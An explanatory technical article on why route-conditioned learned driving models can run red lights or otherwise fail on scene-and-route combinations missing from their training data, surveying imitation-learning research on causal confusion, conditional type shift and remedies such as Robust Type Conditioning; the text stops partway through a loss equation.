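# When a learned driving model is given a route its training data never showed: red-light violations and related failures

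## How a driving model is told where to go, and where its training data run out

A driving model, or policy, is a neural network that maps the scene around a car to the car's next movements. Engineers commonly train it on recordings of competent driving and supply the route as a separate input, much as a navigation app gives a driver directions. For example, a car controlled by such a model might be first in line at a red light, with an empty junction ahead. Its planned route runs from the car's bumper, over the stop line and into the street on the left.

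A licensed driver who planned to turn left at a red light would wait for green and then turn. The network has no written rule about red lights. It takes a scene and a route as input, and training has tuned it to output the movement that accompanied similar inputs in the recordings. If the recordings contain many cars waiting at red before a left turn, the car will very probably wait too. If they contain almost none, its behavior depends on how the network generalizes from other situations, and it may commit a red-light violation by crossing the stop line and entering the junction while the signal for its lane is red.

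### Copying a driver, with and without a route

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded expert driving. The expert may be a person or, in a simulator, a program that has access to the exact position of every other car. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, splits the recording into separate moments, each pairing a scene s with the action a that the expert took next. Training then adjusts the network to give those actions the highest probability it can. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) write the objective as maximising the expected value of log π(a | s) over the expert's scenes and actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that the model assigns to action a in scene s.

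That objective does not include a destination. This hardly matters on an open road, where the road itself shows where to steer, but it matters a great deal at a junction. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* that nearly the same camera image can precede a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another, so the image alone does not determine the action. Dean Pomerleau had already noticed this problem in an early road-following network, whose steering could oscillate between the two branches of a fork. Even if a network settled on one branch, the passenger could not tell it which one to take.

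The remedy Codevilla and colleagues proposed, conditional imitation learning, adds the driver's intention to each training example. During recording, the driver pressed a button when approaching a junction to mark the next manoeuvre as left, right or straight, and a fourth command meant "follow the road". In use, a passenger or a route planner supplies the same commands. The researchers trained several networks on two hours of human driving in one simulated town, then tested them there and in a second town on trips of at least a kilometre. The network without any route input reached its destination in 20% of trips in the first town and 26% in the second. A network that used the command to switch between specialised output branches succeeded in 88% and 64% of trips. When the command was just another input alongside the image, the success rates were 78% and 52%, and the researchers noted that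 this design does not force the network to take the command into account.

(The success rates carry no information about red lights. The human driver in those two hours avoided collisions but drove through traffic lights and stop signs as if they were not there.)

Researchers soon applied the method to real streets. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained a policy on about 30 hours of driving in a European city and tested their models over 35 km of urban streets, on routes absent from the training data. A route-conditioned model, which receives a route intention alongside the scene, can therefore drive routes that no one recorded. This result does not establish how the model will handle a particular route in a particular scene.

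### Forms of route intention

"Route intention" here covers any input that tells the model where to go, and the form makes a practical difference.

Of the common ways to tell a driving model where to go, a route line gives the most detail. In the system of Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo, a search over a lane-level map produces a path, which the driving model receives as a sequence of points. During data collection, the human driver was assigned to follow the path the search ranked best. That path is the logged route, and any other feasible path through the same recorded scene is a novel route.

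Target points are sparser. Each is a map position in the centre of the lane some distance ahead, and in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, successive points are about 30 m apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained one network twice, once with target points and once with commands such as "turn right". With target points it completed 84% of its routes on average, against 56% with commands, and it never strayed from the route. It did better with target points because it learned to steer straight at them. This usually works because the expert's path always passes through the target point, and it brings a drifting car back to the middle of its lane. But when the point lies beyond a bend, steering straight at it makes the car cut the corner into the opposing lane.

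Commands are even cruder, as in the Waymo dataset that *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes. It has only three, for going straight, left or right, and its makers derived each one from the path the car drove over the next ten seconds. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how such labels can mislead. In one, a car goes straight on at a roundabout but gets the label "turn left" because the circular road carries it sideways. In the other, a driver changes lanes to prepare for a distant turn while the command is still "go forward".

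The newest way to give a driving model its route is in language. Hua and colleagues give their model turn-by-turn text, like a phone's spoken directions, that states the current action, its distance and the next action. They also give it a few points along the road. In their tests, the text and points together worked better than either alone.

### Pairs of scene and route that the data lack

The route-conditioned model π(a | s, g) gives the probability of action a given scene s and intention g. Behaviour cloning maximises the average of log π(a | s, g) over recorded triples (s, g, a). This average includes only pairs (s, g) that someone drove, so it does not constrain the model's output for a pair with no near neighbours in the recordings. A network can therefore reach a perfect training score and still take any action for such a pair.

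Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, made this precise for goal-directed imitation in general. Their smallest example has five states and two demonstrators. The recordings cover every step of a path from state 2 through state 3 to state 4, but neither demonstrator ever travels from 2 to 4 in a single run. A model trained on the pooled runs has therefore never received the input "in state 2, heading for state 4", and nothing guarantees that it will choose the right action. Even unlimited data from the same two demonstrators would not help, because they have zero probability of producing that pair of state and goal. In experiments, existing methods of this kind failed on such pairs even with abundant data.

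In traffic, the more common problem is a pair that occurs very rarely, rather than one that never occurs. In an invented example, a fleet records 10,000 approaches to a junction.

- 1% of the drivers turn left, which leaves 100 approaches.
- 40% of those meet a red light, which leaves 40.
- 2% of those also have a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, which leaves 0.8.

The engineers should therefore expect fewer than one example of a driver who wants to turn left, faces a red light and has a pedestrian ahead. There is about a 45% chance that the dataset contains none. None of these conditions is unusual on its own. If the same rates hold for every approach, the recordings contain 4,000 red lights, 200 crossing pedestrians and 100 left turns. Collecting 100 examples of the combination would take 1.25 million approaches, and each further condition, such as rain, a cyclist or a separate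 arrow signal for the turning lane, would multiply the number of approaches needed.

Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, call a state "out-of-combination" when training covered each of its elements but never all of them together. Their example is a driver who must avoid a tree and wait for a pedestrian at the same time, having encountered each only separately. They contrast this with ordinary distribution shift, where the same situations occur in training and in use but in different proportions. Their elements are objects in the scene, but the argument also applies if the route is counted as another element. Both kinds of gap produce what engineers call out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs or combinations of inputs that were rare or absent in the training data.

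Recorded driving consists mostly of near-straight travel in the middle of a lane. Hawke and colleagues found this in their own recordings and had to reweight the data to compensate. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of logs for difficult scenes and kept about 0.03% after human review. The navigation command also varies little in such scenes. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) tried to read the command from a driving network's internal activations, but had to leave out scenes of emergency braking, giving way and overtaking because the command was nearly constant or strongly imbalanced in those groups. A model trained on such data gets little evidence about how to combine an unusual command with, say, an emergency stop.

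Recording more driving does not reliably solve the problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that performance can fall as a dataset grows. They attribute this to common behaviours accumulating faster than rare ones.

Networks can still generalise to unfamiliar pairs, sometimes well, depending on the design of the model and its training. Duan and colleagues got better results on new combinations from a diffusion model (a network that builds its plan by removing noise step by step) than from plain behaviour cloning. Ghugare and colleagues relabelled recorded moments with goals from other, overlapping runs and improved performance by a factor of up to 2.5. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) trace part of the difficulty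 to how a network encodes states, and report gains from an encoding that places states close together when they follow one another in time. Developers have to add these methods, because the basic training objective does not supply them.

### Covariate shift and causal confusion

Two older problems of imitation learning look similar and need separate treatment, because their remedies differ.

The first problem is covariate shift. A small steering error takes a cloned model to a position the expert never occupied, and its next error there is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a model that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's own situations can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 errors, compared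 with an expected 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) started a behaviour-cloned planner close to the edge of the road, and it steered too little and drifted off. The same planner recovered after training by self-play in simulation, which often visits such positions, whereas expert recordings rarely contain them.

The car at the red light has made no such error. It stands exactly where hundreds of recorded drivers stood, and only the pairing of this scene with this route is new. The standard remedy for covariate shift, DAgger, lets the model drive, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. That fills in the positions the model drifts to. It fills in missing routes only if someone also sends the model along those routes while collecting. (The two problems can of course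 follow one another: a bad output for an unfamiliar pair soon puts the car somewhere unfamiliar as well.)

Causal confusion is a model's reliance on an input that correlates with the right action in the data but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a thought experiment in which two networks learn to brake from images through the windscreen. The first network's images include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The second network's images have the dashboard masked. The first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the indicator, so it can ignore a pedestrian in the road. Both networks score well on recordings, but on the road the first brakes only when the indicator is already on, so it brakes too late or never.

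Wang and colleagues also measured this effect in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in an experiment cited by De Haan and colleagues. A network given the car's own past path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove. A version of the effect occurs at red lights. A stopped car in a recording is nearly always still stopped an instant later, so a cloned model can learn to associate low speed with not accelerating and fail to pull away when the light changes. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

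A route intention can become a misleading cue in the same way. If "turn left" mostly accompanied cars that were already moving through the junction, the command becomes evidence that it is time to go. The risk is greater when engineers derive commands from what happened next in the recording, because in use the planner has to pick the command before the future has happened. This mismatch is called conditional type shift.

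### Testing on recordings and testing at the wheel

Whether these faults show up depends on the test. An open-loop test compares the model's planned movement with a recording, which stays the same whatever the model plans. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its actions determine the scenes it meets next. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared results from the two kinds of test for many networks and found a surprisingly weak correlation. Two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how they drove.

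An open-loop test of a novel route has no recorded movement to compare with the model's, because the recorded driver went somewhere else. Testing on the logged route instead tends to overstate the model's ability. Bronstein and colleagues observe that the other vehicles in the recording were reacting to a car following that route, so their movements can reveal the route to the model. A closed-loop test also goes wrong if the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements, since no one will brake or yield for a car that has turned off the recorded path. A fair test of a novel route therefore needs reactive agents, which are simulated road users that respond to the tested car.

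### Follow, ignore or blend

When a scene and a route never appeared together in training, a model may follow the route even if the scene calls for something else. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) describe a CARLA policy as "goal-fixated". When the target point was in an adjacent lane, the policy steered aggressively towards it regardless of the traffic in between, and it did the same when the point lay inside an obstacle. This happened in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility was not the cause. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes a case in which the planner SparseDrive receives the command "turn right" too early, while the road still bends left before a right-hand exit. The planner steers right at once, into the lane divider. At the junction described in the opening, a model that followed its route in this way would run the red light.

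A model may also ignore the route and do what the scene alone suggests. Wu (2025) reports in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that trajectory-scoring planners disregarded more than 30% of alternative commands at intersections. At a red light this failure might go unnoticed at first, because the car waits as it should before driving straight on instead of following the route.

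The same network can ignore a false command in one scene and follow one in another. Hua and colleagues gave the planner TransFuser false commands in two scenes. At an open intersection where the recorded driver had turned right, it failed to carry out "go forward" or "turn left". At a roundabout, "turn right" produced a path against the flow of traffic. A model's disregard for its route in one place is therefore poor evidence that it will disregard its route in another.

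The output may also be a blend of the two. Jaeger and colleagues trained TransFuser on an expert that drove at only four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h). The network's own target speeds covered the whole range in between, because a model that must output a single value can lower its average error by choosing one between the likely values. The network slowed down when approaching a green light that might turn red, and in some scenes slowing like this prevented collisions. But at a light that is already red, a compromise between standing still and turning left would take the car slowly over the stop line.

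## Intentions inferred from the recorded future, and the red-light example

A button press or an assigned path shows where a driver meant to go, but most recorded traffic includes neither. A sensor car logs the movements of hundreds of other drivers, but not their intended routes. Researchers who want to use intention as a model input therefore have to infer it from what each driver did next. Igl, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* how an intention inferred this way can cause a car to enter a junction on red.

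Igl and colleagues, from Waymo and the University of Oxford, wanted simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. These have to reproduce the whole range of human driving in the right proportions, but models trained by imitation tend to drop the rarer behaviours. A common remedy is to split the job into two levels, where the upper level picks an intention g and the driving model π(a | s, g) carries it out. The researchers call g the agent's "type", since it can also cover driving style or attentiveness.

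Training uses three networks. An encoder, e(g | τ), compresses a whole recorded trajectory τ, including its future part, into a type. The driving model reconstructs the trajectory from the scene and the type, and a reconstruction loss penalises any difference. The third network, the prior p(g), learns how often each type occurs in the data. In use there is no recorded future to compress, so the prior draws a type at random.

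A trajectory depends not only on the driver but also on when the light changed and whether the car ahead moved off, and the reconstruction loss does not prevent the type from encoding these facts. Even a plain goal position can encode them. Suppose a driver's goal is defined as the car's position eight seconds later, and cars pull away from the line at 2 m/s². If the light turns green after two seconds, the goal is 36 m ahead. If it turns green after six seconds, the goal is 4 m ahead, and if it stays red, the goal is the stop line. A model trained on such goals can learn to infer the waiting time from the distance, so it does not need to use the light.

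The stop-line case also gives the driver a false intention. *TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) points out that a driver waiting at a red light when the recording ends does not want to be there, just as a pedestrian in the middle of a crossing does not want to stay there. According to the paper, treating these positions as intentions does no harm when predicting the rest of a recording, but it would teach a driving model a wrong causal relationship.

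Igl and colleagues introduced the term conditional type shift for the resulting mismatch: in training the type always agrees with what is about to happen around the car, and in use it does so only by luck. (A similar mismatch can arise between vehicles when one car's private instruction leaks into another's behaviour, as Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026), in *CaFe*, describe.)

### A traffic light with two states

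To isolate the problem, Igl and colleagues reduce driving to a single decision at a traffic light. The light is equally likely to be red or green, and the driver either stops or goes. An attentive driver stops at red and goes at green, but with probability ε the driver is inattentive and does the opposite. The light is outside the driver's control, whereas attention is a property of the driver. The paper doesn't give ε a value, but 2% makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

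The encoder attaches one binary label to each recorded case. The label could record the action, with 0 for "stopped" and 1 for "went", or attention, with 0 for "attentive" and 1 for "inattentive".

| Light | Driver's action | Share of the data | Action label | Attention label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stop | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Red | Go | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Green | Go | 49% | 1 | 0 |
| Green | Stop | 1% | 0 | 1 |

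With action labels, the driving model can follow the label and ignore the light. With attention labels, it has to use the light too, responding normally if the label is 0 and doing the opposite if the label is 1. Both kinds of label allow the model to reproduce every recorded action exactly, so the reconstruction loss is zero either way, and minimizing it favors neither.

The action labels and the attention labels lead to different behavior when they come from the prior. Under the action labels, 1 occurs in 49% + 1% = 50% of the data, so it is sampled half the time whatever the light shows, and the car crosses on red half the time. Under the attention labels, 1 occurs in 2% of the data, and the car crosses on red 2% of the time, as the recorded drivers did. Over 1,000 approaches, 500 of them at red, the car commits 250 violations under the action labels and 10 under the attention labels.

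If ε is zero, every recorded driver paid attention, and under the action labels the pair "red light, label 1" never occurs in training. The network's response to that pair then depends on how it generalises, and it might stop. Igl and colleagues say only that the car goes if the network keeps following the label. If ε is 2%, the pair makes up 1% of the training data, always with the action "go", so a network that reproduces the data perfectly has to go. In use, the pair makes up 25% of all cases, and that network runs the light in every one of them.

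An obvious repair is to condition the prior on the light's colour before drawing a label. This works in the two-state model, because at red the prior would draw the action label 1 only 2% of the time. Some traffic simulators do something like it. *IntTrajSim* (2025), which models cars at signalised junctions, infers one of 25 hidden modes from the recorded future during training, and its prior then draws a mode based on the current situation. The modes are meant to cover drivers who brake early for a red light, brake late or do not brake at all. *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025) also trains a network to infer hidden intentions with access to future observations.

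But a prior conditioned on the current scene can match the intention only to what is visible at the time of sampling. If the intention is sampled once and the light changes four seconds later, the sample still can't reflect that change. This fix also doesn't work when a passenger or route planner supplies the intention. Someone who wants to turn left wants to do so whether the light is red or green, so the intention has to be independent of the light.

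### The theorem

Igl and colleagues turn the example into a general result using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. S is the scene, A is the recorded action, Â is the model's action in use, G_e is a type from the encoder, and G_p is a type from the prior. H(A | G) is the uncertainty about the action left once the type is known, and I(S; A) is how much knowing the scene reduces uncertainty about the action.

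The theorem has three assumptions:

- The model reconstructs the training data perfectly.
- H(A | G_e) < I(S; A). The type then reveals more about the action than the scene leaves open, so part of what it carries duplicates something visible in the scene.
- H(A | G_e) = H(Â | G_p). The model leans on the type as heavily in use as it did in training.

Therefore I(S; Â) < I(S; A), meaning that the scene influences the model's actions less than it influenced the recorded drivers'. If the model's actions are as varied overall as the recorded ones, then H(Â | S) > H(A | S), so the model is harder to predict from the scene than a human driver is.

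The paper's proof uses a three-variable version of mutual information, but the main argument is short. Because the type is sampled from the prior independently of the scene, the scene can account for at most the variation in action that remains once the type is fixed. Therefore I(S; Â) ≤ H(Â | G_p). By the third assumption, H(Â | G_p) equals H(A | G_e), which is less than I(S; A) by the second.

In the two-state model with ε at 2%, the light provides 0.86 bits of information about the recorded action, leaving 0.14 bits of uncertainty. Action labels determine the action, so H(A | G_e) is 0, the second assumption holds, and the light's influence on the model drops from 0.86 bits to zero. Attention labels leave a full bit of uncertainty, because an attentive driver is equally likely to stop or go when the light is unknown, so the second assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

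The theorem describes what happens if a model gets outside facts from its type, but does not establish that training will produce such a model. It also covers only the one-moment model. Over a longer drive, the scenes a car meets depend partly on its own type, which Igl and colleagues say complicates the theory. They still expect the same difficulty to arise, with all future chance events taking the role of the light.

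### Choosing an intention is an intervention

Causal language, which de Haan and colleagues used for the dashboard brake indicator, describes the fault well. In the training data under the action labels, the light is green in 98% of cases with label 1, so observing a 1 is good evidence of green. But when the prior or a passenger sets the label to 1, the light is green in only 50% of cases, because choosing a label doesn't change the signal. Statisticians write setting the variable as do(g) to distinguish it from observing the same value. A model trained only on observed labels and then given chosen ones relies on a correlation that no longer holds.

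De Haan and colleagues had shown that such interventions can correct causal confusion if one also knows what the expert would have done under them. Here that would mean knowing how the recorded driver would have behaved at the same light with a different intention, which no recording shows.

Robust Type Conditioning, or RTC, is the substitute that Igl and colleagues propose. It divides each training batch in two. In one part the encoder supplies the types as before, and the model has to reproduce the recorded trajectory. In the other the prior supplies types drawn at random, so there is no matching trajectory to reproduce. The only demand there is that the driving should look real. A discriminator, a second network trained to tell recorded driving from the model's, judges this by scoring each scene and action. The full loss is

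L_RTC = E_encoder[ λ·L_adv + L_rec + β·L_kl ] + E_prior[ λ·L_adv ]

where E_encoder and E_prior are averages over the two parts of the batch. L_rec is the reconstruction loss, L_adv is the penalty for driving that the discriminator finds unrealistic, and L_kl pulls the prior and the encoder's output towards each other. The weights λ and β set the balance.

Since the driving model cannot tell which source a type came from, it cannot use leaked timing in one half of the batch and ignore it in the other. A model that used the action labels would do well on the encoder's types, but on the prior's types it would drive through half its red lights. Recorded drivers hardly ever do this, so the discriminator would penalise it. Information about the driver remains useful, because acting on it looks realistic whatever colour the light is.

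The L_kl term pushes in the same direction, since it limits how much information the type can carry. Action labels take one bit per case and attention labels only 0.14, so in the two-state model the code that uses fewer bits is also the sound one. How much this helps in practice depends on β, and it may well not be enough in real traffic, where leaked timing makes reconstruction much easier.

RTC has two limits that matter for red lights. First, the discriminator can only refine behaviour that is already close to realistic, so the method relies on the network generalising reasonably well to a swapped type. Second, the standard is human driving rather than the law. If 2% of recorded drivers run the light, a model trained perfectly with RTC will also run it 2% of the time, which is appropriate for a simulated road user but not for a car that carries passengers.

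### What the experiments measured

In the first test, which was artificial, an expert moves from the centre of a plane towards one of two slowly drifting goals, picking the lower one 75% of the time. The expert chooses the goal, but the goals' starting positions and drift are random. A hierarchical model without the correction, which Igl and colleagues call the naive hierarchy, matched the 75/25 split very well but was worse at staying close to its goal, while RTC did well on both.

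The second test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has 487,000 nine-second segments of real traffic. Each method had 20 training runs. The flat baseline in the table is an adversarial imitation method with no type. The naive hierarchy adds a type from the encoder to the same adversarial training, and RTC also adds types drawn from the prior. The last column gives the average distance from the recorded path for the best of 16 attempts.

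| | Segments with a collision | Time off the road | Best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 1.16% | 0.68% | |
| Flat baseline | 5.39% | 0.89% | 1.34 m |
| Naive hierarchy | 35.08% | 1.83% | 1.12 m |
| RTC, continuous type | 4.23% | 0.68% | 1.15 m |
| RTC, discrete type | 4.21% | 0.74% | 1.12 m |

Adding an inferred type multiplied collisions by about 6.5, and also training on randomly drawn types brought them below the baseline. The gap is far larger than the spread between training runs, which was under one percentage point for all these methods. The naive hierarchy and RTC differ mainly in whether the model was ever trained on types that did not match the recorded future, so the comparison between them is fairly clean.

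The naive hierarchy ties for best in the last column, which scores each model by its closest attempt, because with 16 draws at least one type usually happens to fit what the recorded traffic did. Choosing a model by this score alone could therefore mean choosing one that crashes in a third of its segments.

The experiment measured collisions and off-road driving, not red-light violations. The car that enters the junction on red is the paper's illustration of the mechanism. Igl and colleagues attribute the naive hierarchy's collisions to types that carry information such as when to brake or pull away. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not measure which outside facts had leaked into the types, and they name the unpredictable behaviour of other road users as the source of chance in this dataset. Vehicles the model did not control also replayed their recorded movements, which would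 raise every method's collision rate, perhaps most for the method with the worst timing.

### Red lights counted in TrafficBots

Zhang and colleagues did count red-light running, on the same dataset, when they compared two ways of giving simulated drivers an intention. One was a goal, taken from the driver's last recorded position. The other was a destination, a piece of road they found by extending the recorded path along the map. The destination indicates where the driver was heading but not when they would arrive. *TrafficBots V1.5* (2024) restated the reason for choosing destinations, which is that a goal tied to the end of the prediction window leads to causal confusion.

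With destinations, 1.31% of vehicles ran a red light. With goals, 1.35% did, or 1.40% if the goal still applied after the car had reached it. Collisions rose more clearly, from 11.5% to 12.3% and 15.1%, as did the share of vehicles that stopped for no reason, from 19.1% to 20.2% and 23.3%. The red-light differences are too small to be strong evidence, especially since the rate was 1.29% for a model given no destination.

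The same study includes two other comparisons of red-light running. Each simulated driver also has a "personality", a hidden variable that the encoder infers from the complete recording. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit on how much information this variable could hold, simulated drivers followed the recorded paths more closely (an average error of 0.47 m instead of 0.80 m), but red-light running rose from 1.31% to 1.56%. They concluded that the model was memorising the future instead of learning to drive. The rise was much larger with plain behaviour cloning. A cloned model without personality or destination ran the light in 1.59% of cases and collided in 21.9%, while a cloned model with both ran it in 4.27% and collided in 33.4%. Because both inputs were added together, the result does not show which one caused the increases.

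These trials probably understate the problem. The simulation replayed the recorded traffic lights and took each driver's personality from the same recording, so any leaked timing still matched the lights ahead. The trials therefore did not include the mismatch that Igl and colleagues describe, in which the timing comes from one recording and the lights from another.

A model can pick up the recorded future from its own simulated past as well as from an explicit intention, as *UniMM* (2025) found. The paper studies traffic models that choose among several candidate movements and choose again every half second. To prepare a model for its own errors, the researchers let it drive during training and steered it back towards the recording by picking, at each step, the candidate that best matched what the real driver did next. When the match covered the next four seconds, the simulated past contained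 hints about the future the model was supposed to predict. A score for realistic interaction between vehicles fell from 0.805 to 0.775, although the individual movements became more realistic. When the match covered only the half second until the next choice, the interaction score rose to 0.810.

### Routes that leave out the timing

If the leak comes from timing, one remedy is to define the intention without timing. Waymo researchers had done this in a traffic simulator a year before the theorem. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes each driver's goal as a route, which is a sequence of lane segments. A route into the street on the left is the same sequence whether the car gets there in four seconds or in forty. The system lists every route that branches out from the car's starting lane and takes the one closest to the recorded path as the true goal. A second network learns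 to propose such routes from the opening scene.

The collision rates suggest that this works. Adding routes to an adversarially trained model lowered its collision rate from 9.48% to 7.39% on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and adding them to a behaviour-cloned model changed it from 24.65% to 23.27%. Neither model showed a jump like the naive hierarchy's, which reached 35%. But on Waymo's own larger dataset, in runs of 20 seconds instead of ten, the cloned model collided more often with routes (30.33%) than without (25.56%).

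A list of lanes cannot express how someone drives. Two drivers with the same route may differ in speed, in the gap they leave and in how closely they watch the signal. *Symphony* leaves these personal traits to future work. In the 2023 experiment, its method matched the distribution of turns better than the flat baseline did but, as expected, was worse at matching how far drivers got, which depends on style. Its collision rate was 6.39%.

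Routes remove most of the leak but probably not all of it. Some drivers turn right because the light ahead is red, so their route contains information about the light. Igl and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that drivers may change their intent with the traffic, and leave that case to later work. When a car never leaves the stop line during the recording, its path fits the left, right and straight routes about equally well, so the choice between them is close to arbitrary.

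Left, right and straight commands can contain information about timing, depending on how engineers make them. According to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planners UniAD, DMAD and SSR take their command from the path the car drives over the next three seconds, and planners built for the NAVSIM benchmark take theirs from the next five. Under the three-second rule, a car that waits 20 seconds in a left-turn lane is presumably labelled "go straight" for most of that time, because it will not move within the next three seconds. The label becomes "turn left" only when the car is about to start turning, which means the light has changed or is about to. A passenger who wants to go left would say "turn left" for the whole 20 seconds.

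A longer window weakens the effect but does not remove it. Xu and colleagues use a ten-second window, and their commands carry no explicit information about speed, but a one-minute wait would still produce the same pattern. Labels that describe speed make the leak explicit. *Hint-AD* (2024) added labels such as "stationary" and "accelerate", computed from the car's average acceleration over the next four seconds. If a driving model received "accelerate" as an input at a red light, the label would in effect reveal that the light was about to turn green. Experiments would be needed to determine how much existing planners depend on such cues.

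### Conditioning on a good result

The same problem arose independently in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A popular shortcut is to train a model to predict the next action from the current state and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To use the model, one requests a high return and takes the predicted action. Decision Transformer is the best-known example. The return plays the role of the intention, and during training it is calculated from the recorded future.

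*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the flaw with a gambling game. The player can take a safe action, which always pays 1, or either of two gambles, and the recorded players chose each of the three equally often. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the recorded players who received exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took that gamble and got lucky. A model asked for a payoff of 1 copies those proportions, so its expected payoff is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data would not help, because the proportions are already exact.

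Their theorem gives the exact condition under which such a request is safe. A model that copies recordings ending in an outcome z will reliably reach z if and only if, given the actions taken so far, knowing that the recording ended in z does not change the probabilities of what the world does next. "Turned left" can meet this condition, but "got through the junction within ten seconds" does not, because the recordings that qualify are mostly those in which the light happened to be green.

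The remedy also resembles RTC. Paster and colleagues train a network to sort recordings into groups, and penalise it whenever a group label helps to predict what happens next in the environment. The labels then reflect the player's actions rather than chance. The driving model, or player, is conditioned on the average return of a group instead of the return of a single run. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, this won about 80% of games, against about 60% for conditioning on raw returns. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the results of conditioning on raw returns.

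*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies the argument to driving. In its example, one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance, and another leads to 6 or 4. A model asked for a 10 always takes the first action, although the second is better both on average and in the worst case. The proposed method learns two hidden variables instead of one, the first for what the tested car intends and the second for what the world may do, including a change of lights. The planner then looks for the intention with the best worst-case outcome. In simulated driving, this method did better than methods that don't separate the two variables. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) follows the same principle by conditioning only on what the agent controls, and reports gains where outcomes depend heavily on chance. This method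 does not solve the separate problem of combining pieces from different recordings.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating only the successful recordings can never make a policy worse, provided that "success" means achieving the real aim and the model fits the data exactly. If chance decides most outcomes, the policy barely changes. On this account, the failures that Paster and colleagues found come from a mismatch between the success criterion and the real aim. A moderately high threshold for success can speed up learning, but a very high one favours actions with erratic results.

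An invented example shows how the criterion for success can affect a model's behavior at a red light. Suppose 2% of recorded drivers go at red and 90% of those get across unharmed, while everyone who waits is safe. If success means safety, drivers who go make up 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.98), or 1.8%, of the successes, slightly below their original share. Now suppose success means getting across unharmed within ten seconds, and the light changes in time for 20% of those who wait. Drivers who go then make up 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.196), or 8.4%, of the successes. A model trained to imitate this second set would run the red light more than four times as often as the recorded drivers, even though the recordings are the same in both calculations.

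## Waymo's test of a route-conditioned planner on novel routes in San Francisco

Even a route that leaks no timing information can send the car somewhere the recorded driver was not going. Bronstein and colleagues tested this case by giving their driving model novel routes through recorded scenes from San Francisco and letting it drive in simulation. The model was a research prototype that had not yet driven a real car.

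### A route search and a learned driver

The planner has two levels. The upper level is a conventional search over a map and involves no learning. Each node of the map is a fixed point in a lane, and each link is a manoeuvre from one point to another, such as staying in lane, turning, merging or changing lanes. The weight of a link is proportional to the time cars have historically needed for it, so the path with the lowest total weight has the earliest expected arrival. On many stretches of road the search finds several paths, and the one with the lowest total weight became the logged route, which the model received in training.

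The search fixed the route in advance, so unlike the inferred types in Igl and colleagues' traffic light example, the route could not encode when the light would change or when the car ahead would pull away.

The lower level is the driving model. It receives the car's own recent movement, the movements of other road users, points from the map, the traffic-light signals and the route. It outputs a small change in the car's state, which the simulator adds to the current state to get the next one. The model draws this change from a mixture of eight bell curves. One curve can represent waiting and another going, so the model can avoid the in-between speeds that TransFuser produced.

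The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving, cut into 10 million ten-second segments. The segments presumably overlap a good deal, because without overlap they would last nearly 28,000 hours, which implies an average speed of only about 4 mph. Bronstein and colleagues put everything a vehicle recorded on a given day in the same part of the dataset, to keep near-copies of training scenes out of the test.

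### What adversarial training adds

Bronstein and colleagues combined behaviour cloning with an adversarial method in which the model drives during training. Each round has three steps:

1. The model drives a simulated car from the start of a recorded scene, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.
2. A discriminator, like the one in Robust Type Conditioning, learns to tell the states that the model reached from those that the human driver reached.
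3. Training adjusts the driving model so that the discriminator takes its states for human ones.

The complete loss is

L = λ_D·L_D + λ_P·L_P + λ_BC·L_BC

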